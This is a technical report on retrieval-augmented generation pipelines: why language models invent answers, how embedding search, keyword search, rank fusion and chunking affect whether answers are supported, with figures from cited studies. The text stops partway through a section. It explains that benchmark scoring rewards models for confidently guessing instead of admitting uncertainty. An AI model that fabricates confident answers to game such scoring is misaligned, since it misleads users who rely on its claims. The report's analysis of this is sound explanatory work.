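# Retrieve-then-rerank pipelines and unsupported answers: how grounding works and when context-only instructions fail

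## The pipeline and the claim that it prevents unsupported answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. A retrieve-then-rerank pipeline searches in two stages. The first quickly picks candidates from the whole collection, and the second, which is slower, reorders them more precisely. The model receives the top few, usually with an instruction to use nothing else. Companies that sell these systems have claimed that this stops the model from making things up.

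### What a language model knows, and why it invents

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on a large body of text (pretraining), adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its predictions fit that text well. What the model can then state without looking anything up is stored in those parameters, so researchers call it parametric knowledge. This knowledge stops growing when training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that it leaves out a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Further training could add them, but that requires access to the parameters, which many commercial models do not expose. Further training also costs more as the material grows, and it damages some of the model's existing abilities.

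A model that lacks an answer often makes one up, which is usually called hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Part of the explanation lies in what pretraining rewards. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook treatment, puts it simply: training aims at a plausible continuation of the text, which need not be a true one, and where the model lacks the answer the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test, since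 one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at no less than roughly twice the rate at which it missorts statements. Spelling follows patterns, so a model sorts it well. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts of that kind they derive, in a simplified setting,

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

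If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. National capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later stages of training reduce hallucination, but the way developers score models counteracts this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess to maximize its score. If abstaining earned *t* points, guessing would score higher on average only when *p* > *t*. Deducting *L* points for each wrong answer has the same effect, with *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), so a three-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above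 75% confidence. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, training on human preferences can also encourage hallucination when the truth is not what people want to hear.

The model that writes the answers in a retrieval pipeline has usually been trained this way, so it tends to guess there too.

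### The pipeline, step by step

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, describes the appeal of retrieval as turning a closed-book exam into an open-book one. A model asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* can probably answer from memory. For an obscure case it may produce a plausible but wrong year, whereas a system that looks the case up first has the date in its prompt.

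Private documents make the contrast sharper. Take an invented company with a long staff handbook, and a manager who asks: "How many weeks of paid parental leave does a contractor in Dublin get?" The main chapter on leave covers employees only and gives them sixteen weeks. An appendix covers contractors and gives those in Ireland four. Neither figure is public, so parametric knowledge cannot supply the answer except by luck. The pipeline handles the question like this:

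1. **Cut.** Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the handbook into chunks, often of a few hundred words each. The leave chapter yields several chunks and the appendix yields others.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. An index stores the embeddings.
3. **Retrieve.** When the question arrives, the system embeds it too. The retriever returns the *N* chunks that lie nearest to it, which form the candidate pool.
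4. **Rerank.** A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each candidate and scores the pair.
5. **Keep.** The system keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores and drops the rest. The kept chunks are the passages.
6. **Instruct.** The software builds a prompt from the passages, the question and a context-only instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the passages and to say so when they do not suffice.
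7. **Generate.** The language model, in this role the generator, writes an answer or abstains.

The search has two stages because comparing embeddings is faster than reranking. A system can compute the embeddings of all its chunks in advance, so it can quickly compare a new question with millions of them. The reranker has to process every pair of question and chunk afresh, which is practical only for a short list.

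### Where the design came from

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined two kinds of memory. The parametric one was BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, and the non-parametric one was an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

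p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator gives the answer when it has that passage. An answer scores well if it is likely given passages that the retriever ranked highly.

One benefit was that the system's knowledge could be updated by replacing the index, without retraining. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking about political offices, using a list of 82 world leaders who had changed between 2016 and 2018. The system named the right person about 70% of the time with the index from the matching year, but at most 12% of the time with the index from the wrong year. A year later, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) argued that chatbots make up less when they use retrieval.

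That first system had no reranker. *Re2G* (Glass, Rossiello and colleagues, 2022) added one between retrieval and generation. Its retriever and a traditional keyword search each supplied twelve candidates. The reranker scored them all on one scale, and the top five went to the generator.

In both systems, the builders trained the generator on the task, with retrieved passages in its input, until it used them well. Most current systems instead place the passages in the prompt of a general-purpose model without further training, a practice Tang and colleagues call the default. These systems rely on a sentence or two of instruction for work that training did in 2020.

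By 2026, the fixed sequence of steps has an alternative called agentic RAG, in which the language model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at NVIDIA. It starts with a retriever's results for the original question, then rewrites the query and calls the same retriever again until it produces a final list of documents. On a benchmark of business documents, the agent averaged 9.2 searches per question with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.4 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. It ranked documents better than a single search with the same embeddings. However, it took 107 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.67 for the single search, and read about 764,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of input.

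The older pipeline is still used, both on its own and as a component that agents call. Tang and colleagues still consider a fixed workflow potentially cheaper to run and more reliable for simple queries, although a single search cannot recover from a bad query. Agents can also give unsupported answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists skipping retrieval as an option when an agent judges that it already knows the answer, and such an answer rests on parametric knowledge alone. An agent that searches and finds nothing cannot easily tell whether the information is missing or the query was badly worded, according to *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026).

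### Supported is not the same as correct

"Hallucination" is an awkward word for testing any of this because its meaning has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Researchers on machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarization, it meant text that the source document did not support, even if the text happened to be true. As models came to answer questions without a source, it increasingly meant a false statement. An answer can be unsupported by its source without being false. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who tests general knowledge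 might not, because it is true.

Liu and colleagues would settle such cases by requiring evaluators to specify which body of facts they treat as true and which source takes precedence in a conflict. In a pipeline with a context-only instruction, the reference is fairly clearly the passages, which override the model's memory. But their definition counts only claims that contradict the reference. A context-only instruction is stricter because it also forbids claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.

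It is cleaner, then, to ask two questions of every answer. An answer is supported if every claim in it follows from the supplied passages, and correct if it is true. The handbook question can produce all four combinations:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Four weeks", with the current appendix among the passages | "Six weeks", from an old copy of the appendix that nobody removed from the collection |
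| **Unsupported** | "Four weeks", a lucky guess when the passages cover only employees | "Sixteen weeks", the employees' figure applied to a contractor |

The bottom left cell is easy to overlook because a test that checks only whether answers are true counts it as a success. Lewis and colleagues listed such answers among their system's advantages. On one standard set of questions, it was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held clues that implied the answer. In the other cases the model presumably drew on its own memory, which was legitimate in a system designed to combine that memory with retrieved text but would be a fault under a context-only instruction.

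The top right cell represents a limit of grounding. Even when grounding works perfectly, a pipeline passes on the errors in its documents.

The table leaves out abstention because a model that declines to answer makes no claim to check. The response "the passages do not say" is correct if the appendix never reached the generator, but it is an over-refusal if the appendix was there, since the manager then misses an answer that was in the passages. Because models can abstain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, though it grants that some questions will stay unanswerable however well a system searches.

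### The argument in four premises

Magesh and colleagues collected several bold claims from companies that sell research tools to lawyers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which covers the citations but not necessarily the sentences they accompany. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Casetext came closest to giving a reason, saying its assistant did not make up facts because the company required it to use known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all". The marketing often did not define "hallucination". Researchers were still checking such systems two years later, in work such as *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026).

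Casetext's reason can be spelled out as an argument. Suppose someone asks a question that the collection can answer. The pipeline gives a supported answer if:

1. the passage that answers the question enters the candidate pool;
2. that passage survives reranking and selection, and so reaches the generator;
3. when the passages fall short, the model says so;
4. when the passages suffice, the model uses them correctly and adds nothing.

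Each premise can fail on the handbook question. The leave chapter covers parental leave at length, while the appendix may mention it in only a line, so the retriever may fill the pool with chunks about employees. If the appendix does reach the reranker, the reranker may still score it too low. A generator that receives only the employees' chapter may answer "sixteen weeks". One that receives both may mix them up, or add a remark about Irish law that appears in neither.

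If the third and fourth premises held without exception, the pipeline would never give an unsupported answer, however bad its search was, but it would abstain often. The first two premises make the system useful. They matter for safety only because the third is fallible, and better search reduces how often the model faces passages that fall short. When the collection cannot answer a question, better search does not help, and preventing an unsupported answer depends entirely on the third premise.

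A little arithmetic shows how the parts combine. Let *s* be the share of questions for which the kept passages suffice, meaning that they contain what a definitive answer needs. Let *m* be the share of those questions on which the generator misuses the passages or adds to them, and *g* the share of the remaining questions on which it answers anyway. The overall rate of unsupported answers is then

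*u* = *s* · *m* + (1 − *s*) · *g*.

With invented figures of *s* = 0.9, *m* = 0.02 and *g* = 0.5, the rate is 0.018 + 0.05, or just under 7%. Nearly three quarters of the unsupported answers come from the 10% of questions where the search fell short. A builder who checked only questions with good passages would measure a rate of 2%.

Each of the next eight sections tests one of the four premises. The sections on embedding search and chunking cover the first premise, and those on reranking and the choice of *N* and *k* cover the second. The sections on passages that lack the answer and on the context-only instruction cover the third, and those on the influence of the model's memory and on misreading cover the fourth. The report then turns to measurements of complete systems, where all four premises matter at once.

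## Embedding search and what it misses

The first premise holds only if the passage that answers the question enters the candidate pool. In embedding search, whether it does depends on how close its chunk's embedding is to the question's.

### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

A retriever of this kind is a dual encoder. One encoder turns the question into a vector (the list of numbers that forms its embedding), and another, often the same network, does this for each chunk. No model reads the two texts together. In Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), the 2020 system that established the recipe, similarity is the dot product of the two vectors:

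sim(*q*, *d*) = E_Q(*q*) · E_P(*d*)

Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. Most current models scale every vector to length 1, so the two measures give the same value.

Training teaches the encoders which texts should lie close together. Developers collect questions, each with a chunk that answers it, and contrast that chunk with others that do not. For one question the contrastive loss is

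*L* = −log [ exp(*s*₊/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*_d/*τ*) ]

where *s*₊ is the similarity of the matching chunk, the sum runs over all the chunks in the comparison including that one, and *τ*, the temperature, is a small constant that controls how much a difference in similarity matters. Suppose the matching chunk scores 0.8, two others score 0.6, and *τ* is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.79 and the loss 0.24. If training pushes the other two down to 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. The non-matching chunks usually include the answers to other questions in the same training batch. Developers add "hard negatives", which resemble the right chunk but do not answer the question.

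At search time, the system looks for the stored vectors nearest to the question's vector. Comparing the question's vector with every stored vector is exact but slow for a very large collection, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One method groups the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the question's vector. Another links each vector to its neighbours and follows the links towards the question's vector. Both methods are much faster than an exact search but occasionally miss a chunk that it would have found.

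### Measuring the first premise

The standard measure of a candidate pool is recall:

recall@*N* = relevant chunks among the first *N* results / relevant chunks in the collection

averaged over many questions. If exactly one chunk answers each question, recall@*N* is simply the share of questions for which the first premise holds. It also caps everything downstream, since a reranker can only reorder what it receives.

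*From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar measure, the share of questions for which at least one of the first *N* chunks contains the answer. The study used real Google queries and the same kind of Wikipedia index as Lewis and colleagues. DPR succeeded on 48.7% of the questions with one chunk, 79.2% with 20 and 85.7% with 100, so one question in seven still had no answer among 100 candidates. Newer retrievers do better on many tests, but the gains from enlarging the pool typically shrink as it grows.

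Recall also depends on how closely the questions resemble the training pairs. *RAGAL* (2026), an account of a technical support assistant at a government agency, describes a retriever that its developers trained further on past support tickets. Recall@10 rose from 0.663 to 0.850 on tickets but fell from 0.881 to 0.849 on the agency's documents. The developers noticed the drop only after building a separate test for documents. Further training on automatically generated questions about the documents reversed the drop and kept the gain on tickets.

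### What a single vector loses

The same vector represents a chunk for every question anyone might later ask about it. It captures the general subject well but has limited room for details. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) warns that a high similarity score can reflect overall relatedness without accounting for the specific detail that makes a text relevant.

Embedding search can miss names and identifiers. Tang and colleagues consider keyword search safer for rare strings such as product codes and proper names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple classifiers can predict them.

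For the same reason, embedding search probably has trouble with numbers and negation. "Contractors are entitled to four weeks" and "Contractors are not entitled to six weeks" share their subject and most of their words, so an encoder that mainly captures the subject will place them close together. This is harmless if the manager asks what contractors get, since both sentences are relevant. But if someone asks which staff are *not* entitled to leave, chunks about staff who are entitled to it may be just as close to the query.

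Embedding search also has difficulty with queries that combine several conditions. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* by building ANDOR, a shopping test with 50,000 product descriptions. Each query names seven to nine requirements, such as colour, material and occasion, and lists several acceptable values for each. Only products that meet every requirement count as relevant. Each query has exactly two such products, and many of the others fail just one requirement.

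Agarwal and colleagues compared single-vector embeddings with multi-vector ones, which keep a separate vector for each token. A multi-vector system matches each query token with the most similar document token and averages the results, so one unmet requirement noticeably lowers the score. They tested Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce both kinds. After the same additional training, its multi-vector recall@2 was about double its single-vector recall@2, and its recall@100 was 62% higher. They also prove that for some tasks with this logical structure, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of requirements, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. The proof does not cover ANDOR itself.

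The handbook question is a small example of this. It asks about parental leave for a contractor in Dublin. The chapter for employees closely matches the topic, and its only mismatch is that it doesn't cover contractors.

### Is the vector too small?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether some sets of results are out of reach for any single-vector model. Take *n* documents, and suppose that for every possible set of *k* of them there should be a query that ranks exactly those *k* on top, with each scoring at least 2*γ* above all the rest. Queries for two different sets must then lie at least 2*γ* apart. Only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in *d* dimensions, which gives

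*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/*γ*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. With *γ* = 0.1 and a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The bound therefore bites when a query has hundreds of relevant documents. It is no obstacle to finding one appendix.

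Their experiment was more alarming. The LIMIT dataset consists of 50,000 short profiles listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two right answers. These come from a group of just 46 profiles, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair within the group. The results, for embeddings at full size, were:

| System | Recall@2 (%) | Recall@100 (%) |
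|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 85.7 | 93.6 |

Qwen3 had the highest score of the six single-vector models on BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, and nearly the lowest on LIMIT. A high leaderboard rank therefore doesn't guarantee good retrieval from an unusual collection. But LIMIT is very unusual because its queries share relevant documents far more than queries in the ordinary benchmarks Weller and colleagues compared it with, so there is no reason to expect recall as low as 5% on typical questions.

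Weller and colleagues' own data suggest that the models failed for some reason other than the number of dimensions, which the team blamed. When they dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair of 46 documents. Real models with up to 4,096 dimensions could not solve even the version of the test with only those 46 documents.

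Two later papers further weaken the dimensional explanation. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) consider retrieving sets of *k* relevant documents from a collection of *n*. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary and sufficient to make the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents as wide as possible, up to a constant factor. When *k* is 2, growing the collection from a million documents to a billion raises the required number of dimensions by only about half.

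Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to how questions are encoded. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known right answers to search for the question vector that would retrieve them best. These vectors achieved a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while actual question encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 learned its training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8% on new ones, whereas a multi-vector model reached 99.8%.

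The 95% figure needs some care because it relies on hindsight. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some vector will separate almost any two documents from the rest, but an encoder may not be able to work out that vector from the question's wording. Wikum and colleagues construct a task in which a perfect encoder exists but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to find it, though the task is artificial. Longer vectors alone are therefore unlikely to fix a pipeline's poor recall, and adding a second search that works differently has a better chance.

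### Keyword search and reciprocal rank fusion

The usual second search is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a chunk by the question's words that appear in it:

BM25(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) · *f*(*a* + 1) / [*f* + *a*(1 − *b* + *b* · |*d*|/*L*)]

The sum runs over the words *t* of the question. IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for words that few chunks contain, *f* is how often the word occurs in this chunk, and |*d*|/*L* is the chunk's length relative to the average. Typical constants are *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so in a chunk of average length, ten occurrences count about twice as much as one.

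BM25 needs no training and handles rare strings well. In the Wikipedia test by Abdallah and colleagues, it was far behind DPR with one chunk (22.1% against 48.7%) but much closer with 100 (78.3% against 85.7%). It does worse when the query and the text use different words for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46-profile version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. On the handbook question, the appendix would score higher in BM25 for containing "contractor", but BM25 would not match "Dublin" with "Ireland". An embedding model probably places the two close together.

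Because the two methods tend to fail on different questions, Tang and colleagues call a hybrid of both a robust default. Their scores are on different scales and cannot simply be added. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only the positions:

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of *d* in each list)

A passage that ranks 1st in one list and 50th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.0255. One that ranks 5th and 6th scores 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.0305, so it ranks higher. The conventional constant of 60 makes agreement between the lists count for more than a single first place. With a constant near zero, the first passage would rank higher, scoring about 1.02 against 0.37.

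This preference can push down a relevant passage that only one method finds. A passage ranked first in one list but missing from the other scores 0.0164, less than one ranked 50th in both (0.0182). If only BM25 finds the appendix, fusion may place it below dozens of chunks with middling ranks in both lists. A reranker can still move it up if the candidate pool is large enough to include it.

### The HaluBench comparison

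Better recall should mean fewer unsupported answers. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti (2025) tested this in *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, using HaluBench, which has 13,867 questions from six datasets, each paired with the passage it is based on. They compared BM25, embedding search and a hybrid, and counted a retrieval as successful when the question's own passage appeared in the top three. The hybrid used weighted reciprocal rank fusion with a very small constant instead of 60.

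For each method, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 300 of the questions using the top three passages. It was instructed in the prompt to say that the context was insufficient if it was uncertain. One person labelled every answer as correct, hallucinated or "insufficient context", which presumably means that the model abstained. MAP in the table measures ranking quality and reaches 1 when the right passage always comes first. The three methods rank in the same order on NDCG, a second such measure, from 0.732 for BM25 to 0.915 for the hybrid. The last three rows are averages calculated from the results that Mala and colleagues give for each of the six datasets.

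| | BM25 | Embedding search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP@3 | 0.724 | 0.768 | 0.897 |
| Correct | 42% | 49% | 80% |
| Hallucinated | 21% | 29% | 9% |
| Insufficient context | 37% | 22% | 10% |

The hybrid was best on every measure. Embedding search retrieved better than BM25, yet its answers contained more hallucinations. Most of the difference comes from questions about COVID-19, where the hallucination rate was 58% with embedding search and 20% with BM25. On financial questions, the BM25 pipeline hallucinated in only 8% of cases, largely because 84% of its responses fell under "insufficient context". In the earlier formula, a better retriever raises *s*, the share of questions with sufficient passages, but the total can still go up if *g*, the rate of answering without them, also rises. Embedding search may raise *g* because the insufficient passages it retrieves look more relevant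 than BM25's, making the model more likely to answer.

The hybrid's advantage is large, but its cause is unclear. Only the hybrid added synonyms to the question before searching, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to fusion. The study also did not measure support separately, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the gain was in support. "Hallucinated" covered answers that were factually wrong or that the passages did not back up, and the annotator judged them by comparison with a reference answer. A lucky guess from memory could therefore pass as correct. The study does show that the hybrid pipeline gave more correct answers and fewer bad ones, on a modest sample with one annotator.

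### The search always returns something

A retriever returns the *N* chunks with the highest scores, however low those scores are. If the manager asks whether the company pays for pet insurance and the handbook never mentions it, the pool fills with chunks about health insurance and other benefits.

The usual training gives little basis for choosing a minimum similarity below which to discard results. The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between a question's similarities, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. A score of 0.7 can therefore mean different things for two different questions. The sigmoid loss instead evaluates each pair separately against a common threshold, but according to Weller and colleagues, developers of text retrievers almost never use it because it has performed worse.

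Rank fusion discards the information in the scores. A chunk that ranks first in both lists gets a fused score of 2/61, or 0.0328, whether it answers the question or is just the least irrelevant text in the handbook.

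## Cutting documents into chunks

A retriever can only return chunks that exist, so builders must decide where each chunk begins and ends before anyone asks a question. Tang and colleagues point out that this is the one indexing decision builders cannot avoid. The exception is a small collection, which can go into the prompt whole. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a blog post from September 2024, advised doing this for collections of fewer than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages.

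### The unit searched and the unit read

A chunk has two jobs: it is the unit that the retriever searches and the unit that the generator reads.

Search tends to work better with short chunks, because many embedding models build a chunk's vector by averaging its tokens' vectors. A sentence about contractors contributes about half of the average in a two-sentence chunk, but only about a twentieth in a twenty-sentence chunk. A question about contractors will usually be closer to the shorter chunk's vector. *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaning of long chunks as "over-compressed".

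Longer chunks are easier to understand because sentences depend on their surroundings. Chunks that are too short are also harder to find by search. Günther and colleagues split a Wikipedia article on Berlin into sentences and compared each one with the word "Berlin". The opening sentence, which names the city, had a cosine similarity of 0.85, while the next, which begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants", had 0.71.

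The best length therefore depends on the collection. In *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of retrieval from chemistry texts, chunks of 128 tokens did worse than longer ones in most settings, and the gains from longer chunks levelled off at medium to large sizes. The choice of embedding model mattered more than the chunking method.

### When a cut changes the meaning

Suppose the handbook's chapter on leave opens with "This chapter applies to employees only." Five hundred words later it says, "All staff in our European offices receive sixteen weeks of paid parental leave." Anyone who reads the chapter from the start knows that "all staff" means employees. If a cut separates the two sentences, the second chunk seems to cover the contractor in Dublin as well.

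A generator that receives this chunk and answers "sixteen weeks" has followed the context-only instruction, because the passage supports the answer even though it is false. The same answer would have been unsupported if the generator had received the whole chapter. Because of the cut, the rate *u* of unsupported answers does not count this error. A checker that compares the answer with the passages will also miss it, so someone would have to open the handbook to find the mistake.

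A cut can also split the answer between two chunks. Neither chunk then contains the whole answer, so no retriever can satisfy the first premise with a single chunk. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests for this before searching. Its software cuts texts into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, drops very short ones, and records whether any remaining chunk contains the known answer.

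### Where to cut

The simplest method slides a window of fixed length along the text. With windows of 512 tokens and an overlap of 25, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to 512 and the second covers 488 to 999. The overlap can keep a short sentence intact when it straddles a boundary, but it doesn't help when a sentence depends on another one 500 words earlier.

Overlap also enlarges the index. If each chunk shares a fraction *r* of its tokens with the one before, the number of chunks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), so a 20% overlap means 25% more chunks. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlap. They ran a complete pipeline, without a reranker, on real Google queries about Wikipedia. They instructed the generator, Ministral-8B, to answer only from the context and otherwise to output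 "NONE". Overlap changed the share of exactly correct answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. Chunks that ended at sentence boundaries did better than plain windows.

Bennani and Moslonka also varied the chunk size from 50 to 500 tokens while holding the total length of the passages fixed. The model abstained more often with larger chunks, probably because fewer of them fit, so the passages came from fewer places. They recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens. They measured correctness and abstention, but not whether the passages supported the answers.

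More elaborate methods split text by meaning. Semantic chunking embeds every sentence, compares each with the next, and cuts at the sharpest drops in similarity, typically the largest 5%. LumberChunker has a language model read successive stretches of text and identify where the topic shifts. Proposition chunking uses a language model to rewrite the text as separate factual statements, each of which becomes a chunk.

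*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on two tasks. The first was finding a detail within a single book, tested with 3,000 questions about 100 literary works. The second was finding the right document in each of six collections from the BEIR benchmark. The table gives the results for Jina v3, one of the four embedding models tested. Higher scores are better, but the two columns use different scales.

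| Method | Within one book (DCG@10) | Across documents (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 0.457 | 0.495 |
| Fixed windows, 256 tokens | 0.435 | 0.485 |
| Groups of five sentences | 0.388 | 0.472 |
| Semantic chunking | 0.411 | 0.473 |
| LumberChunker | 0.564 | 0.469 |
| Propositions | 0.418 | 0.389 |

LumberChunker was clearly the best method within books, with all four embedding models. Across documents it did no better than splitting at paragraphs, and it processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for paragraph splitting. The first column is probably the better guide for a long handbook, where finding the right part is harder than finding the right document. But its scores favor long chunks, because Zhou and colleagues counted a chunk as relevant if any of it overlapped with the paragraph containing the answer.

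Chunk length confounds many such comparisons. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) avoids this by comparing two sets of chunks with the same average length, about 250 tokens. One set came from fixed windows. The other followed sections that a language model marked out after reading each text without its headings. The texts were 200 Wikipedia articles, with 951 generated questions, and 1,585 research papers, with 4,303 questions from human readers.

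The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a ranking's first ten chunks cover more of the evidence. Cutting at sections raised it by 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on the papers. These modest gains came from moving the boundaries alone. Cutting at the writers' own headings scored slightly higher still on Wikipedia but no higher on the papers.

Even a method that cuts documents where the topic changes might separate the handbook's warning about who the chapter covers from the sentence about parental leave, because the two have different topics.

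### Restoring what the cut removed

Other methods accept the cut and try to bring back the lost surroundings. Late chunking does this inside the embedding model, by embedding before it cuts:

1. The embedding model reads the whole document, or as much as it can take at once, and produces a vector for every token. Each vector reflects the text around its token.
2. The software marks the chunk boundaries on this sequence of vectors.
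3. It averages the token vectors within each chunk.

For chunk *c* with |*c*| tokens, the embedding is

e(*c*) = (1/|*c*|) · Σ *h*_t

where *h*_t is the vector of token *t* and the sum runs over the chunk's tokens. Because the model has read the article's first sentence, the vector for "Its" in the second can now reflect Berlin, and that sentence's similarity to "Berlin" rose from 0.71 to 0.82. On four BEIR collections, with three embedding models, Günther and colleagues measured average gains of 1.5 to 1.9 points out of 100 in nDCG@10.

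Zhou and colleagues reproduced the benefit across documents, but within books, late chunking lowered the average score by 4% to 53%, depending on the embedding model. They suspect that chunks become hard to tell apart when they all absorb the same document's themes. As a remedy, *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) proposes using other chunks from the same document as hard negatives during training, so that the model learns to use the surrounding text without losing what is particular to each chunk.

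Another approach is to embed small chunks and store a link from each one to its parent section. When a small chunk matches, the generator receives the whole section. A match on the sixteen-week sentence would then also bring in "employees only", if the section includes the chapter's opening. However, the prompt is longer and contains more irrelevant text.

Searching small chunks and reading their parents differs from choosing sections first and then searching only inside them. In tests by Kuehlkamp and colleagues, the section-first method did worse than searching all chunks directly. Its first step kept a section containing the evidence for only 60–68% of the Wikipedia questions and 17–20% of the questions about papers. They did not test searching small chunks and reading their parents.

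A third option is to add text to the chunk before embedding it. The added text can be the chunk's heading path, such as "Staff handbook > Leave > Employees", or a sentence or two generated by a language model about where the chunk belongs in the document.

The methods differ in whether the generator sees the restored context:

| Method | What the embedding reflects | What the generator reads |
|---|---|---|
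| Plain chunk | The chunk | The chunk |
| Late chunking | The chunk, in light of the whole document | The chunk |
| Small chunk with parent section | The small chunk | The parent section |
| Added heading or context | The addition and the chunk | The chunk, with or without the addition |

Late chunking might help the retriever recognize that the sixteen-week sentence concerns employees, but the generator would still read "All staff in our European offices". The generator would also miss any added context that the system uses only for the index. In both cases, better search can make the system more likely to retrieve a misleading passage. Anthropic's post suggests that giving the generator the added context, marked as such, may improve its answers. That would restore the warning, but it would also make a language model's summary part of the evidence. If the summary is wrong, an answer can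 be supported by a claim that appears in no document.

### Anthropic's contextual retrieval experiment

Anthropic's post contains the best-known test of added context. Its example is a chunk from a financial filing that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter". The chunk doesn't identify the company or the quarter, so a search for ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023 may miss it.

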